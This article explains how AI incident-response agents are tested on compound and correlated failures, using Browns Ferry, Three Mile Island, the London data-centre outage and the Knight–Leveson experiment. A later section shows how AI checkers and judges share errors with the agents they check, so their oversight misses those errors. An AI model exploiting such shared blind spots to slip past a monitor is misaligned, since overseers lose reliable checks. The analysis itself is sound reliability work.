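# Testing AI Agents on Compound and Correlated Infrastructure Failures

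## What it means for safeguards to fail together

Large technical systems such as cloud services and power grids break in small ways every day, and the public rarely notices. A disk wears out, an engineer enters a wrong setting, or a storm brings down a line. Engineers call such a defect or event a fault, and they call the loss of service that follows if nothing contains it a failure. Safeguards are meant to keep faults from becoming failures. They include backup machines, alarms, limits on how much memory a program may use, and colleagues who must approve risky commands. Any safeguard will sometimes fail to work. Serious outages often begin when two safeguards stop working at the same time, or when a second fault occurs while people are still dealing with the first.

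Companies now use AI agents to help find and repair faults. An agent here is an AI model that works on a task by calling software tools, reading the results and acting again. Most tests of these agents present one fault at a time.

### An agent on call

A modern online service consists of dozens of small programs that each do one job, such as log-in, search or payment, and send requests to one another. An engineer has to be on call for it day and night. As *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes, the engineer receives a stream of alerts, many of them redundant, and has to work out whether anything is really wrong, which symptoms are related, what changed recently, what to do and whether the service has recovered.

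An agent in this role uses the same evidence a person would. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, such as requests per second or memory in use. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. Traces follow a single user's request from program to program and show where it stalled. Alarms go off when one of these signals crosses a threshold. The agent can respond by restarting a program, running more copies of it, sending traffic elsewhere, going back to an earlier version or changing a setting. It can also call a person.

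Google runs an agent of this kind called AI Operator, which *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes as the first responder to production alerts. It investigates several possible causes in parallel and then picks a remedy. It acts alone on minor incidents, but a human engineer must approve critical operations first. After acting, it waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert has not cleared. If it cannot find the cause, or the case lies outside its operating limits, it hands the incident and its notes to a person.

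To test an agent without waiting for a real outage, testers build a working copy of a service and break it on purpose, which is called fault injection. Each complete test case is called a scenario. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a set of such tests, divides a scenario into four parts: the running system, the tools the agent uses to observe and change it, the faults, and the graders that decide whether the agent got it right. In one scenario, the system is a small social network with artificial users, and the fault is a wrong network port on one of its programs. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which an AI model marks against a checklist. Later, the agent reports that it has finished the repair, and a program checks whether the system is healthy again. A grader can also be a person.

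### Four ways to lose a backup and an alarm

Suppose a small online shop has a main server that handles orders, a backup server that takes over if the main one stops, and an alarm that pages the on-call engineer when orders fail. One night the main server's disk breaks. The backup takes over, the alarm goes off, and the engineer replaces the disk in the morning, so the fault does not become a failure.

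Now suppose the disk breaks on a night when the backup is off for maintenance, and the alarm has been dialling an old phone number since the spring. These are concurrent faults, which are present at the same time but not linked. The old phone number is also a latent defect, a fault that stays hidden until particular conditions expose it. The resulting outage is a compound failure, one that requires two or more faults or adverse conditions.

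In a common-cause failure (some engineers say common-mode), the failures share a cause. For example, both servers and the alarm draw power from one cable and a digger cuts it, or both servers received the same faulty update an hour earlier. Nuclear engineers have studied these failures longest, and the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines them as multiple component failures from shared root causes. Guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also counts components that would have failed if they had been needed. This matters for safeguards because a backup is idle most of the time and can be broken for months before anyone needs it.

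A cascading failure spreads because each loss puts more load on what remains. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its handbook for reliability engineers, gives an example that fits the shop if both servers take orders every day. The main server is handling 1,000 requests a second when the other one fails, which raises its load to 1,200. The overloaded server runs short of memory or processor time, starts to crash or miss deadlines, and completes well under 1,000 requests a second. In a larger service, the traffic then moves to the next group of machines and overloads those, sometimes within a couple of minutes.

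A metastable failure continues after its trigger is gone. The standard example is a retry storm. When a customer's browser gets no answer, it sends the order again, which is sensible if the trouble is brief. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, with clients that resend any request still unanswered after four steps. If a short surge leaves 100 requests waiting, the server clears the backlog at five per step and is back to normal after 20 steps. If the surge leaves more than about 140, every new request waits over four steps, so its sender has sent it at least twice by the time it is answered. Thirty customers now generate at least 60 requests per step against a capacity of 35, and the queue grows without limit even though the surge is over. The server spends much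 of its effort on requests it has already answered. Somebody has to break the loop, for instance by blocking traffic for a while or making clients wait longer between attempts.

Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as a metastable failure. Clark and colleagues use the usual definition, a self-sustaining collapse under congestion. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that congestion is only a symptom, and that the underlying cause is a cycle in which each component restores its own stability and destabilises the others in doing so. They report a case at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. The definition matters in practice because an engineer who sees only overload will cut load when changing the order of processing would be enough. The pattern is common under either definition. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues,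 2022) documents 22 such failures at 11 organisations and traces at least 4 of 15 major Amazon Web Services outages in a decade to them.

The categories also overlap. Google's handbook describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and begins to collapse at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not save it, because by then most of the servers are crashing as fast as they restart. If only a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000. This is a cascade that has become metastable. The broadest term, correlated failures, covers any failures that occur together more often than chance would predict, whatever the mechanism.

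Real outages mix these freely. On 20 October 2026, a data centre in Google's London region lost power (Google Cloud, 2026). Two supply lines, A and B, fed the building, and either could carry it alone. Workers had opened the breaker on line B to make repairs when an underground cable fault outside the site cut line A. Batteries took over for the few minutes that diesel generators need to start, but the generators never got the start signal. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, should have sent it. Both ran identical logic and read the same sensors, which were on the outer side of the open breaker. The sensors correctly detected voltage on line B, but that power could no longer reach the building. When the batteries ran out, automatic failover moved the work to neighbouring zones and saturated them. The disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes.

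The failure began with a coincidence (repairs on one line and a cable fault on the other). A common cause then disabled both controllers, and an overload followed next door. The wiring mistake was an especially awkward latent defect because either line could carry the building when the other was out. A tester who tried each fault separately would have found nothing wrong.

### The arithmetic of two safeguards

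How much protection a second safeguard adds depends on a quantity that is easy to overlook. Let A be the event that the shop's backup does not start when it should, and B the event that the alarm does not go off. The chance of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where the last term is the chance that the alarm fails on those occasions when the backup has failed. Say that each of them fails once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion that calls for it. If the two are independent, the state of the backup makes no difference to the alarm, P(B given A) is still 1/100, and they fail together once in 10,000 demands. If they are fully dependent, so that whatever stops the backup also stops the alarm, P(B given A) is 1 and they fail together once in 100. The second safeguard has then added nothing. In between, an alarm that fails in one of every ten cases where the backup has failed gives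 a joint failure once in 1,000.

Checking each safeguard separately gives the same figure, one failure in 100, in all three cases. The cases differ in how often the alarm fails when the backup is already down, and that evidence is slow to collect. In 10,000 demands the backup fails about 100 times. During those 100 failures, the alarm also fails about once if the two are independent, ten times in the middle case, and every time if they are fully dependent. A shop that needs its backup twice a year will never collect enough evidence this way, so its engineers have to look for shared causes in the design or deliberately cause the double fault.

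The London controllers are close to the fully dependent extreme. They used the same program and the same sensors, so the chance that the standby would misread the supply, given that the active one had, was practically 1. The NRC notes that common-cause failures can be a major cause of system failure in highly redundant systems. The formula shows why, since adding copies reduces the risk that they all fail by coincidence but not the risk that a shared cause disables them all.

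### Why the decisions change

When a system has two faults at once, several things that an engineer or agent can usually rely on stop being reliable. Sometimes the responder can still find and repair one fault, then the other, with only twice the work.

When safeguards fail together, the first problem is that the evidence becomes less reliable. In November 2025, Cloudflare (2025), a company whose network carries traffic for many websites, had an outage that began with a change to database permissions. The change caused an automatic process to produce an oversized configuration file, which crashed the software that read it. The process ran every five minutes and at first produced sometimes a good file and sometimes a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Meanwhile, the company's public status page also went down, even though it was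 hosted elsewhere and didn't depend on Cloudflare's infrastructure. Some engineers took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both. Their inference was reasonable, because independent systems seldom fail at once by chance, but in this case the timing was a coincidence. Core traffic took about three hours to return to roughly normal.

Overlapping faults also make evidence harder to interpret, because a single alert can fit more than one fault. In the test runs of Tian and colleagues, which keep several faults active together, between 39% and 76% of alerts were compatible with more than one of the active faults, depending on the application. Finding a fault that explains an alert therefore doesn't prove that the responder has found every fault.

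An outage can disable the monitoring that should report it. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, the infrastructure behind the company's status page also failed, which delayed the first public report by about an hour, according to CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*. An alarm may be silent because the service is healthy or because the alarm itself has failed. An agent that closes an incident once the alert clears would do so in both cases, unless it checks the service another way.

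The right repair for one fault depends on what else is broken, including things the responder has not discovered yet. In that same June outage, the fix worked, but as systems restarted they all called on the same underlying infrastructure at once and overloaded it. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* puts the extra delay at two hours and 40 minutes. Google advises engineers to identify the source of a cascading failure before restarting anything, because freshly restarted servers have lost their caches and work more slowly for a while. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that diverting traffic away from a group of machines may be low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk when the region is at its peak. In London, engineers held off restoring some services after power returned to the building because storage devices were still recovering from the sudden cut, and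 an early restart would have made matters worse.

The usual fallback may also fail. The London staff noticed that the generators were not running and tried to move the load to another supply by remote command. The controllers blocked the command because the sensors still showed live voltage on line B. Staff then switched the site to a standby supply, but the batteries ran out before they finished. An AI agent's last resort is normally a person, and that safeguard depends on a working pager, a working chat system and somebody awake with access to the machines.

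Single-fault tests are still useful. They are easier to grade, and they show clearly whether an agent can reason from symptom to cause. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of AI diagnosis in cloud systems, keeps to single faults for that reason, while acknowledging that concurrent faults produce interleaved alerts that someone would have to disentangle. Many of the skills involved, such as reading logs or knowing what a restart does, should carry over to compound faults, but it is uncertain how far success on single faults predicts success on compound ones.

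The independence formula gives a rough baseline. Suppose an agent repairs 80 of every 100 single faults. If two unrelated faults occur together and each repair is as likely to succeed as before, the agent should repair both in about 64 of every 100 cases (0.8 × 0.8). A score well below 64 would mean that the combination itself adds difficulty, and that the single-fault score overstated the agent's ability. Faults with a shared cause could instead raise the score, since an agent that finds the cause may fix both at once.

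## Redundant equipment and independently written programs that failed together, 1975 to 1990

US nuclear plants typically have two complete sets of safety equipment, Division I and Division II, so that one can protect the reactor if the other fails. The NRC's federal design rules, *10 CFR 50 App A*, require a plant's own power supplies, including the batteries, to perform their safety functions "assuming a single failure". Power from the outside grid must arrive through two physically independent circuits, although both may run along the same strip of land. A designer who meets these rules has shown that one broken component cannot stop the cooling, but not what happens when one event breaks many components.

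### One candle, two divisions

On 22 March 1975, two reactors were running at full power at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The cables that controlled both reactors came together in a cable spreading room below the control room. Workers there were sealing a hole where cables passed through the wall to the Unit 1 reactor building, and they checked for leaks by holding a candle near the seal and watching the flame. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), the air pressure was deliberately kept higher on the workers' side. The draught pulled the flame into some temporary packing, which caught fire, and then pulled the fire through the wall. The workers fought the fire they could see, and by the time anyone realised it was also burning on the other side, it had seriously damaged the control cables of both units.

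The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, 628 of them safety-related, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The damaged cables served both divisions. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) recounts that the fire burned for about seven and a half hours and disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's.

*The Fire at the Brown's Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (Comey, 1976), an article for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, quotes at length from the official investigations. The fire's effects first appeared in the control room as panel indications that made no sense. About 20 minutes after the fire started, Unit 1's emergency cooling pumps came on without being needed. Indicator lights brightened, dimmed and went out. The operator switched off equipment, but it started again. Ten minutes passed before the operator shut the reactor down.

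A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, and without fresh water it would eventually boil dry and its fuel would melt. The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the order of losses on Unit 1. At 12:54, three minutes after the shutdown, the electrical boards powering the cooling systems failed. At about one o'clock, the valves on the main steam line closed, as they were designed to do if control was lost. This stopped steam from reaching the condenser, where it would normally have gone, and the main feedwater pump, which ran on it. A small pump for the control rod drives was still supplying water, but not enough.

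The operators therefore opened relief valves to lower the pressure enough for the condensate booster pump, a low-pressure pump, to get water in. The water level, normally about 5 metres above the fuel, fell to 1.2 metres above it before recovering. At 6:00 p.m. the relief valves failed closed and pressure rose again, so the booster pump could not add water until the operators regained control of the valves at 9:50 p.m.

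Some of the safeguards were already out of action before the fire. Comey reports that electricians had disabled the electrical trigger of the carbon dioxide system in the cable room. The backup hand crank had a metal construction plate behind its glass, and an engineer found the next day that almost all the other cranks in the plant did too. Unit 2's process computer was down for reprogramming. The fire procedure listed two different telephone numbers for reporting a fire. These latent defects and coincidences made a common-cause failure harder to fight.

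Accounts differ on how close the plant came to a meltdown. Comey says it came very close. A calmer account from the journal *Nuclear Safety*, included in the NRC's file on the accident, describes several other ways operators could have gotten water into the reactor, such as using Unit 2's control rod drive pump. But Comey says the operators didn't know they could connect that pump to Unit 1. Both accounts can be correct, because the operators couldn't use a connection they didn't know about. Either way, the duplicated emergency systems were not what kept the fuel covered.

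After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC required plants to keep redundant safety cables at least 20 feet apart or to put fire barriers and active fire protection between them. These precautions look obvious now, but Collins, Levine and colleagues wrote in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976) that many things that seemed evident after the accident had not been evident when regulators licensed the plant.

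### Putting a number on the shared cause

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400, appeared in the same year as the fire and assessed the accident risks of US commercial reactors. It used fault trees, which start from a bad outcome, such as no water reaching the reactor, and work back to the combinations of component failures that would cause it. If the outcome requires two pumps to fail, the simplest calculation multiplies their failure probabilities, which assumes the failures are independent.

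The analysts knew that this could be wrong. Where they suspected a hidden link, they calculated the chance of a joint failure under full independence and under full dependence, then took the geometric mean of the two. For two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands, those chances are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the geometric mean is 1 in 1,000. That is a reasonable guess, but it isn't based on any measurement. Two pumps in the same room would get the same figure as two pumps at opposite ends of the site.

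The engineer Karl Fleming proposed a model in the mid-1970s that replaces the guess with something an analyst can estimate from records. Let Q be the probability that a pump fails when needed. Fleming splits it into two parts,

Q = Q_I + Q_C,

where Q_I covers causes that affect only that pump, such as a worn bearing, and Q_C covers causes that disable every pump in the group, such as contaminated oil. The shared fraction is β = Q_C / Q, from which the beta-factor model takes its name. It follows that Q_C = βQ and Q_I = (1 − β)Q.

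Three pumps can all fail in two ways. Either the shared cause occurs, with probability βQ, or each pump fails for its own reasons, with probability ((1 − β)Q)³. Ignoring the tiny chance that both happen at once,

P(all three fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ.

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that all three pumps fail is (0.9 × 0.01)³ + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0000007 + 0.001, which is about once in 1,000 demands. If the pumps failed independently, it would be 0.01³, or once in 1,000,000.

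Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared term, so adding a pump helps less than making the pumps more reliable or lowering β. A fourth pump makes the first term about 100 times smaller but leaves the total at 1 in 1,000. Pumps that are ten times as reliable lower the total to 1 in 10,000 if β stays the same, whereas the independence formula gives 1 in a billion. Halving β, for instance by moving a pump to another room or buying it from another maker, halves the total.

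The weakness of the beta-factor model is its assumption that a failure event disables either one pump or all of them. Suppose the records of many three-pump systems contain 113 failure events: 108 in which one pump failed, three in which two failed, and two in which all three failed. In total, 120 pumps failed, 12 of them along with others, so β is 12/120 = 0.1. The model treats all 12 as if they came from triple failures, but six came from pairs.

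The multiple-Greek-letter model adds a parameter for each further pump. β is the probability that a pump's failure has a cause shared with at least one other pump, and γ is the probability that such a cause also disables the third. In the example, γ is 6/12 = 0.5. The probability of a shared cause disabling all three pumps becomes βγQ, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the earlier figure. But if the reactor needs two working pumps, losing any two is enough to fail the system. This happens about 15 times in 10,000 demands, against 12 under the beta-factor model. The beta-factor model therefore overestimates the chance of losing all three pumps and underestimates the chance of losing at least two. A group of four pumps needs a third parameter, δ.

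The alpha-factor model uses the same records but counts failure events instead of failed pumps. Its parameter α₃ is the fraction of events that involve exactly three pumps, here 2/113, which converts to the same probability of 1 in 2,000. Counting events is statistically better because three pumps lost to one batch of bad oil are a single observation, and an analyst who counts them as three will be too confident in the result. A tester can also use the fractions to sample scenarios in realistic proportions.

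None of the models overcomes the shortage of data. In the example, the estimate for losing all three pumps is based on two events. By the usual statistics of rare events, the long-run average for a record of that size could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 events, so the estimated probability of 1 in 2,000 could be as low as 1 in 16,000 or as high as 1 in 550. Extra parameters make this worse because they divide the same few events among more categories.

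Engineers respond by pooling records from many plants, but they then have to judge whether an event at another plant could happen at the one they are studying. In the NRC's four-stage procedure for common-cause analysis, analysts first model the system's logic, then pick out groups of components that could plausibly fail together, and only then estimate parameters from historical multiple failures. Choosing the groups also takes judgement. Three identical pumps are an obvious group, but the fire at Browns Ferry linked pumps, relief valves, instruments and telephones that shared little except the route of their cables. No value of β for pumps would have accounted for that fire. The NRC later required a separate fire hazards analysis at each plant.

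### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Pumps wear out separately, but software does not wear out, and two copies of a program given the same input will make the same mistake, as the two identical generator controllers in London did in 2026. In the beta-factor model, β for a design fault in identical copies is 1.

N-version programming was meant to keep redundant programs from failing together. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, all of the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority result. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using the method with N = 2, where there is no majority and disagreement can only serve as an alarm. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much. A Swedish railway system around Gothenburg turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Supporters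 also hoped to save on testing, because several mediocre programs with a vote might be as reliable as one excellent program, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

All of this depended on separately written programs failing independently. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each to write their own version of the same program. Most were seniors or graduate students with little professional experience, but a few had worked as programmers for years. The task came from an aerospace company. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 geometric conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits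 inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. They received answers to their questions by email, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, everyone got the answer. Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program, because testing them all on the same cases would have removed the same faults from all of them.

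They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a twenty-eighth program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier study. Each program had to produce 241 true-or-false values for each input, and a single wrong value or a crash counted as a failure.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst program failed on 9,656 inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs.

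Some coincidences are bound to happen by chance, so Knight and Leveson worked out how many to expect. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the programs are independent, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

A similar sum gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails, and the probability of a coincidence is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the published failure rates, this is about 127 in a million. The observed count of 1,255 is almost ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. Rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level required a result more than 2.33 standard deviations above it.

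The table of shared failures shows that the dependence between versions was very uneven. Version 8, written by a student in Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, written by a student in California, failed on all 323 of those inputs, although it failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall. Many other pairs never failed together.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Faults unique to one program were often ordinary slips, such as typing the index *i* instead of *j*. The shared faults were subtler; for example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting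 that an angle of 180 degrees also means they do. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Voting still helped. A later summary of the data puts the average failure rate at 700 per million inputs for a single version and 40 per million for a majority vote of three, an improvement by a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million inputs, an improvement by a factor of several hundred.

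### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and from several former students. About five years after their first results, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them in turn in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The reply is angry in places, but its arguments are specific enough to evaluate.

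Critics mainly objected that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while programs in the published UCLA experiments that reported a rate failed far more often (27% in one case, although the inputs may have been chosen to be difficult). They also pointed out that the students had done their own testing in addition to the 200 acceptance cases. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. This makes sense if test writers overlook the same cases as programmers.

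In a UCLA study of six versions of a flight-control program, the critics had also found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, so the relevant measure is how often programs fail on the same input. In their own data, programs had failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. The UCLA group had not reported failure rates or tested for independence, so its results could not contradict Knight and Leveson's.

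Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a majority of wrong programs does harm only if they give the same wrong answer. If their answers all differ, the voter at least detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output when one is needed has also failed. Whether a missing output is acceptable depends on the application. Red signals are acceptable on a railway, but an aircraft about to land needs an answer. The same distinction applies to language models, where one model may be used only to detect another's errors.

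The critics had a stronger case on scale. Programs of a few hundred lines may not behave like large ones, and none of the experiments used professional programmers, as Knight and Leveson conceded for their own study and those at UCLA. They also argued that the longer UCLA specification, at 64 pages, dictated so much of the design that it left little room for the programs to differ.

The best evidence came from a replication, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which a group led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA used 20 programs written at four universities. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the replication also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics' central claim, that a stricter process reduces shared failures, remained a conjecture because nobody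 had shown it in a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem and that designers should not count on it where lives are at stake.

### Why independent work gives dependent errors

The students worked independently, but their programs still failed together. A year before the main paper appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had published a model in which this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Of all the programs that competent people might write for a given specification, let θ(x) be the fraction that fail on input x. An easy input has θ near 0, and an input on which half of the programs fail has θ = 0.5.

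Now pick two programs at random. On a particular input x they fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². But the system meets many inputs, so its overall rate of double failure is the average of θ² over all of them, and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The second is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So if some inputs are harder than others, even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins in a place that affects how both land. In one place each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and in another with probability 0.6. If the place is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses instead of 25%.

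The effect is much larger when failures are rare. Suppose 999 inputs in 1,000 are so easy that every program gets them right, and 70% of programs fail on the remaining one. A single program then fails on 0.07% of inputs, the same average as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Two programs fail together on 0.049% of inputs, which is 1,000 times the prediction under independence. A majority vote of three fails on 0.078%, slightly more often than a single program. On any input where more than half of programs fail, a majority vote is usually wrong, and adding programs makes a wrong result more likely.

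Eckhardt and Lee also analyzed a milder case, in which no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail and about 99% of inputs cause no failures. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Running five versions and taking a vote makes the system about 100 times as reliable, while the formula that assumes independent failures predicts a factor of more than 100,000. The system needs 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, instead of the five that formula predicts.

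They had to invent these distributions because nobody had measured θ for a real program. The experiment still fits the idea, since the students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. The model describes an average over pairs of programs, and a particular pair can do better. For example, two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. Knight and Leveson advised against relying on chance to produce such pairs, and recommended looking for common failure modes and designing them out, as hardware engineers do.

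### Do language models make the same mistakes?

N-version programming was too expensive for most uses, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply. The old question of whether programs written separately by students fail together applies to programs written by models too. It also applies when one AI model checks an AI agent's work, because the checker has to fail on different occasions from the agent to be a safeguard.

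The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

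Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often, which explains some of this. Accuracy also mattered, and on Helm it mattered more. Two models from one company agreed about two percentage points more often than other pairs, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13 to 14 points more often. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about more capable models with a different measure. Coming from different companies is therefore weak evidence that two models fail independently. In the oddest case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

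Random choice is a weak baseline for these figures. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both answer correctly and be marked wrong, which could explain part of the effect of accuracy. The measure also differs from Knight and Leveson's, which counted how often programs failed on the same input, whereas Kim and colleagues looked only at shared failures and measured how often the answers matched. The newest models in a third test, on job applications, date from late 2024, so the exact percentages should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

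For checking, both measures matter. Suppose one model answers a question, a second answers it separately, and a person looks only at cases where they disagree. A mistake gets through if both are wrong in the same way:

P(undetected) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given first wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong).

Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent and each picks at random among three wrong answers, both give the same wrong answer, which the check misses, on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 1.3%, of questions. If instead the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and their wrong answers then match 60% of the time, the rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%. The half is an assumption for illustration, and the 60% is the Helm average. The check still catches most of the errors, but it misses between four and five times as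 many as it would if the errors were independent.

Kim and colleagues also measured what happens when one model grades others. They used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as the judge and treated its answers as correct. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it often overrated models from its own company the most. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. An older model could therefore understate a newer agent's progress, and a grader from the agent's own family could miss its faults. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error of each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

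Using one model several times does not avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wu and colleagues, which found that the code one model writes varies less than the code in its training data, and that changing the model's settings or instructions did not fix this. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, all of the versions then come from one narrow population, and an input that is hard for the model is hard for nearly all of them. However, because generating code is cheap, a researcher can have a model write thousands of versions of a program and measure θ directly, which was too expensive to do with students.

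A checker is more useful if it works from different evidence. SREGym's health check on the repaired service, for example, is an ordinary program. It can be wrong too, but it is much less likely than an AI grader to be wrong about the same cases as the agent. Where only a model can do the checking, the job-application test suggests some caution about choosing one purely because it is different. In simulated hiring, employers who each used one of the latest models ended up with better-matched applicants than employers who picked models at random, even though the latest models' errors were more correlated. A less accurate checker therefore needs to be independent enough to make up for its additional errors.

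## Examining human operators on several malfunctions, from 1979

The Browns Ferry fire disabled equipment the operators would otherwise have had. Four years later, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the emergency cooling worked, but the operators turned most of it off because that seemed right from their instrument readings. The accident changed how the NRC examines reactor operators. Today's licence examination includes several malfunctions in each simulator session.

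### What the operators saw at Three Mile Island

Unit 2 had two separate loops of water. The first ran through the reactor core under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. It passed its heat to the second, whose steam drove the turbine. A tank on the first loop, the pressurizer, held water with a cushion of steam on top to absorb changes in pressure. The operators used the pressurizer's water level to judge how much water was in the whole loop, because no instrument measured the level around the core.

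At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the second loop stopped. The turbine shut down, the first loop heated up, a relief valve on the pressurizer opened, and the reactor shut itself down, all within about ten seconds and as designed. Backup feedwater pumps also started. An operator saw them running and believed water was flowing, but someone had left a valve closed on each of the two backup lines. A maintenance tag covered one of the warning lights, and nobody noticed the other. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valves and open them.

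Meanwhile, the relief valve had stuck open and was draining the first loop. Its light on the panel had gone out, so the operators believed it had closed. The light going out meant only that the valve was no longer receiving the electric power that opened it.

After about two minutes, the pressure had fallen so far that emergency pumps began forcing water into the loop. The falling pressure suggested a leak, but the pressurizer level was rising, which suggested too much water. Because water in the loop had started to boil and the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, the level there no longer showed how much water was around the core. According to btw.media, the operators' training emphasised never letting the pressurizer fill completely. A full pressurizer has no steam cushion, so a small disturbance could cause a damaging jump in pressure. Less than five minutes into the accident, the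 operators stopped one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other, which would have been sensible if the relief valve had been closed.

A stuck relief valve would have explained nearly everything the operators saw, but most of the clues also had a harmless explanation. The pipe behind the valve was hot, for example, but it had been hot for a long time because of an earlier leak. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. They later stopped the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating badly because they were pumping steam mixed with water. Someone closed a second valve behind the relief valve at 6:22 a.m. By then much of the core was out of the water, and about half of it eventually melted.

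### What the investigators found

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on. The closed feedwater valves did not significantly affect the outcome, but they added to the confusion while the operators were trying to understand their main problem.

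The Kemeny Commission put much of the blame on training. The simulator the operators had practised on did not prepare them for accidents with multiple failures, and it could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. Candidates could also fail the emergency procedures part of the licence examination and still pass on their average score.

Some people knew of the problem before the accident. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling when the water level rose, but they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors asked for clearer instructions to operators, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident. *Three Mile Island*, a review of eight investigations by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NRC had known of many of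 the deficiencies for some time, but that most had not seemed important under its approach to licensing.

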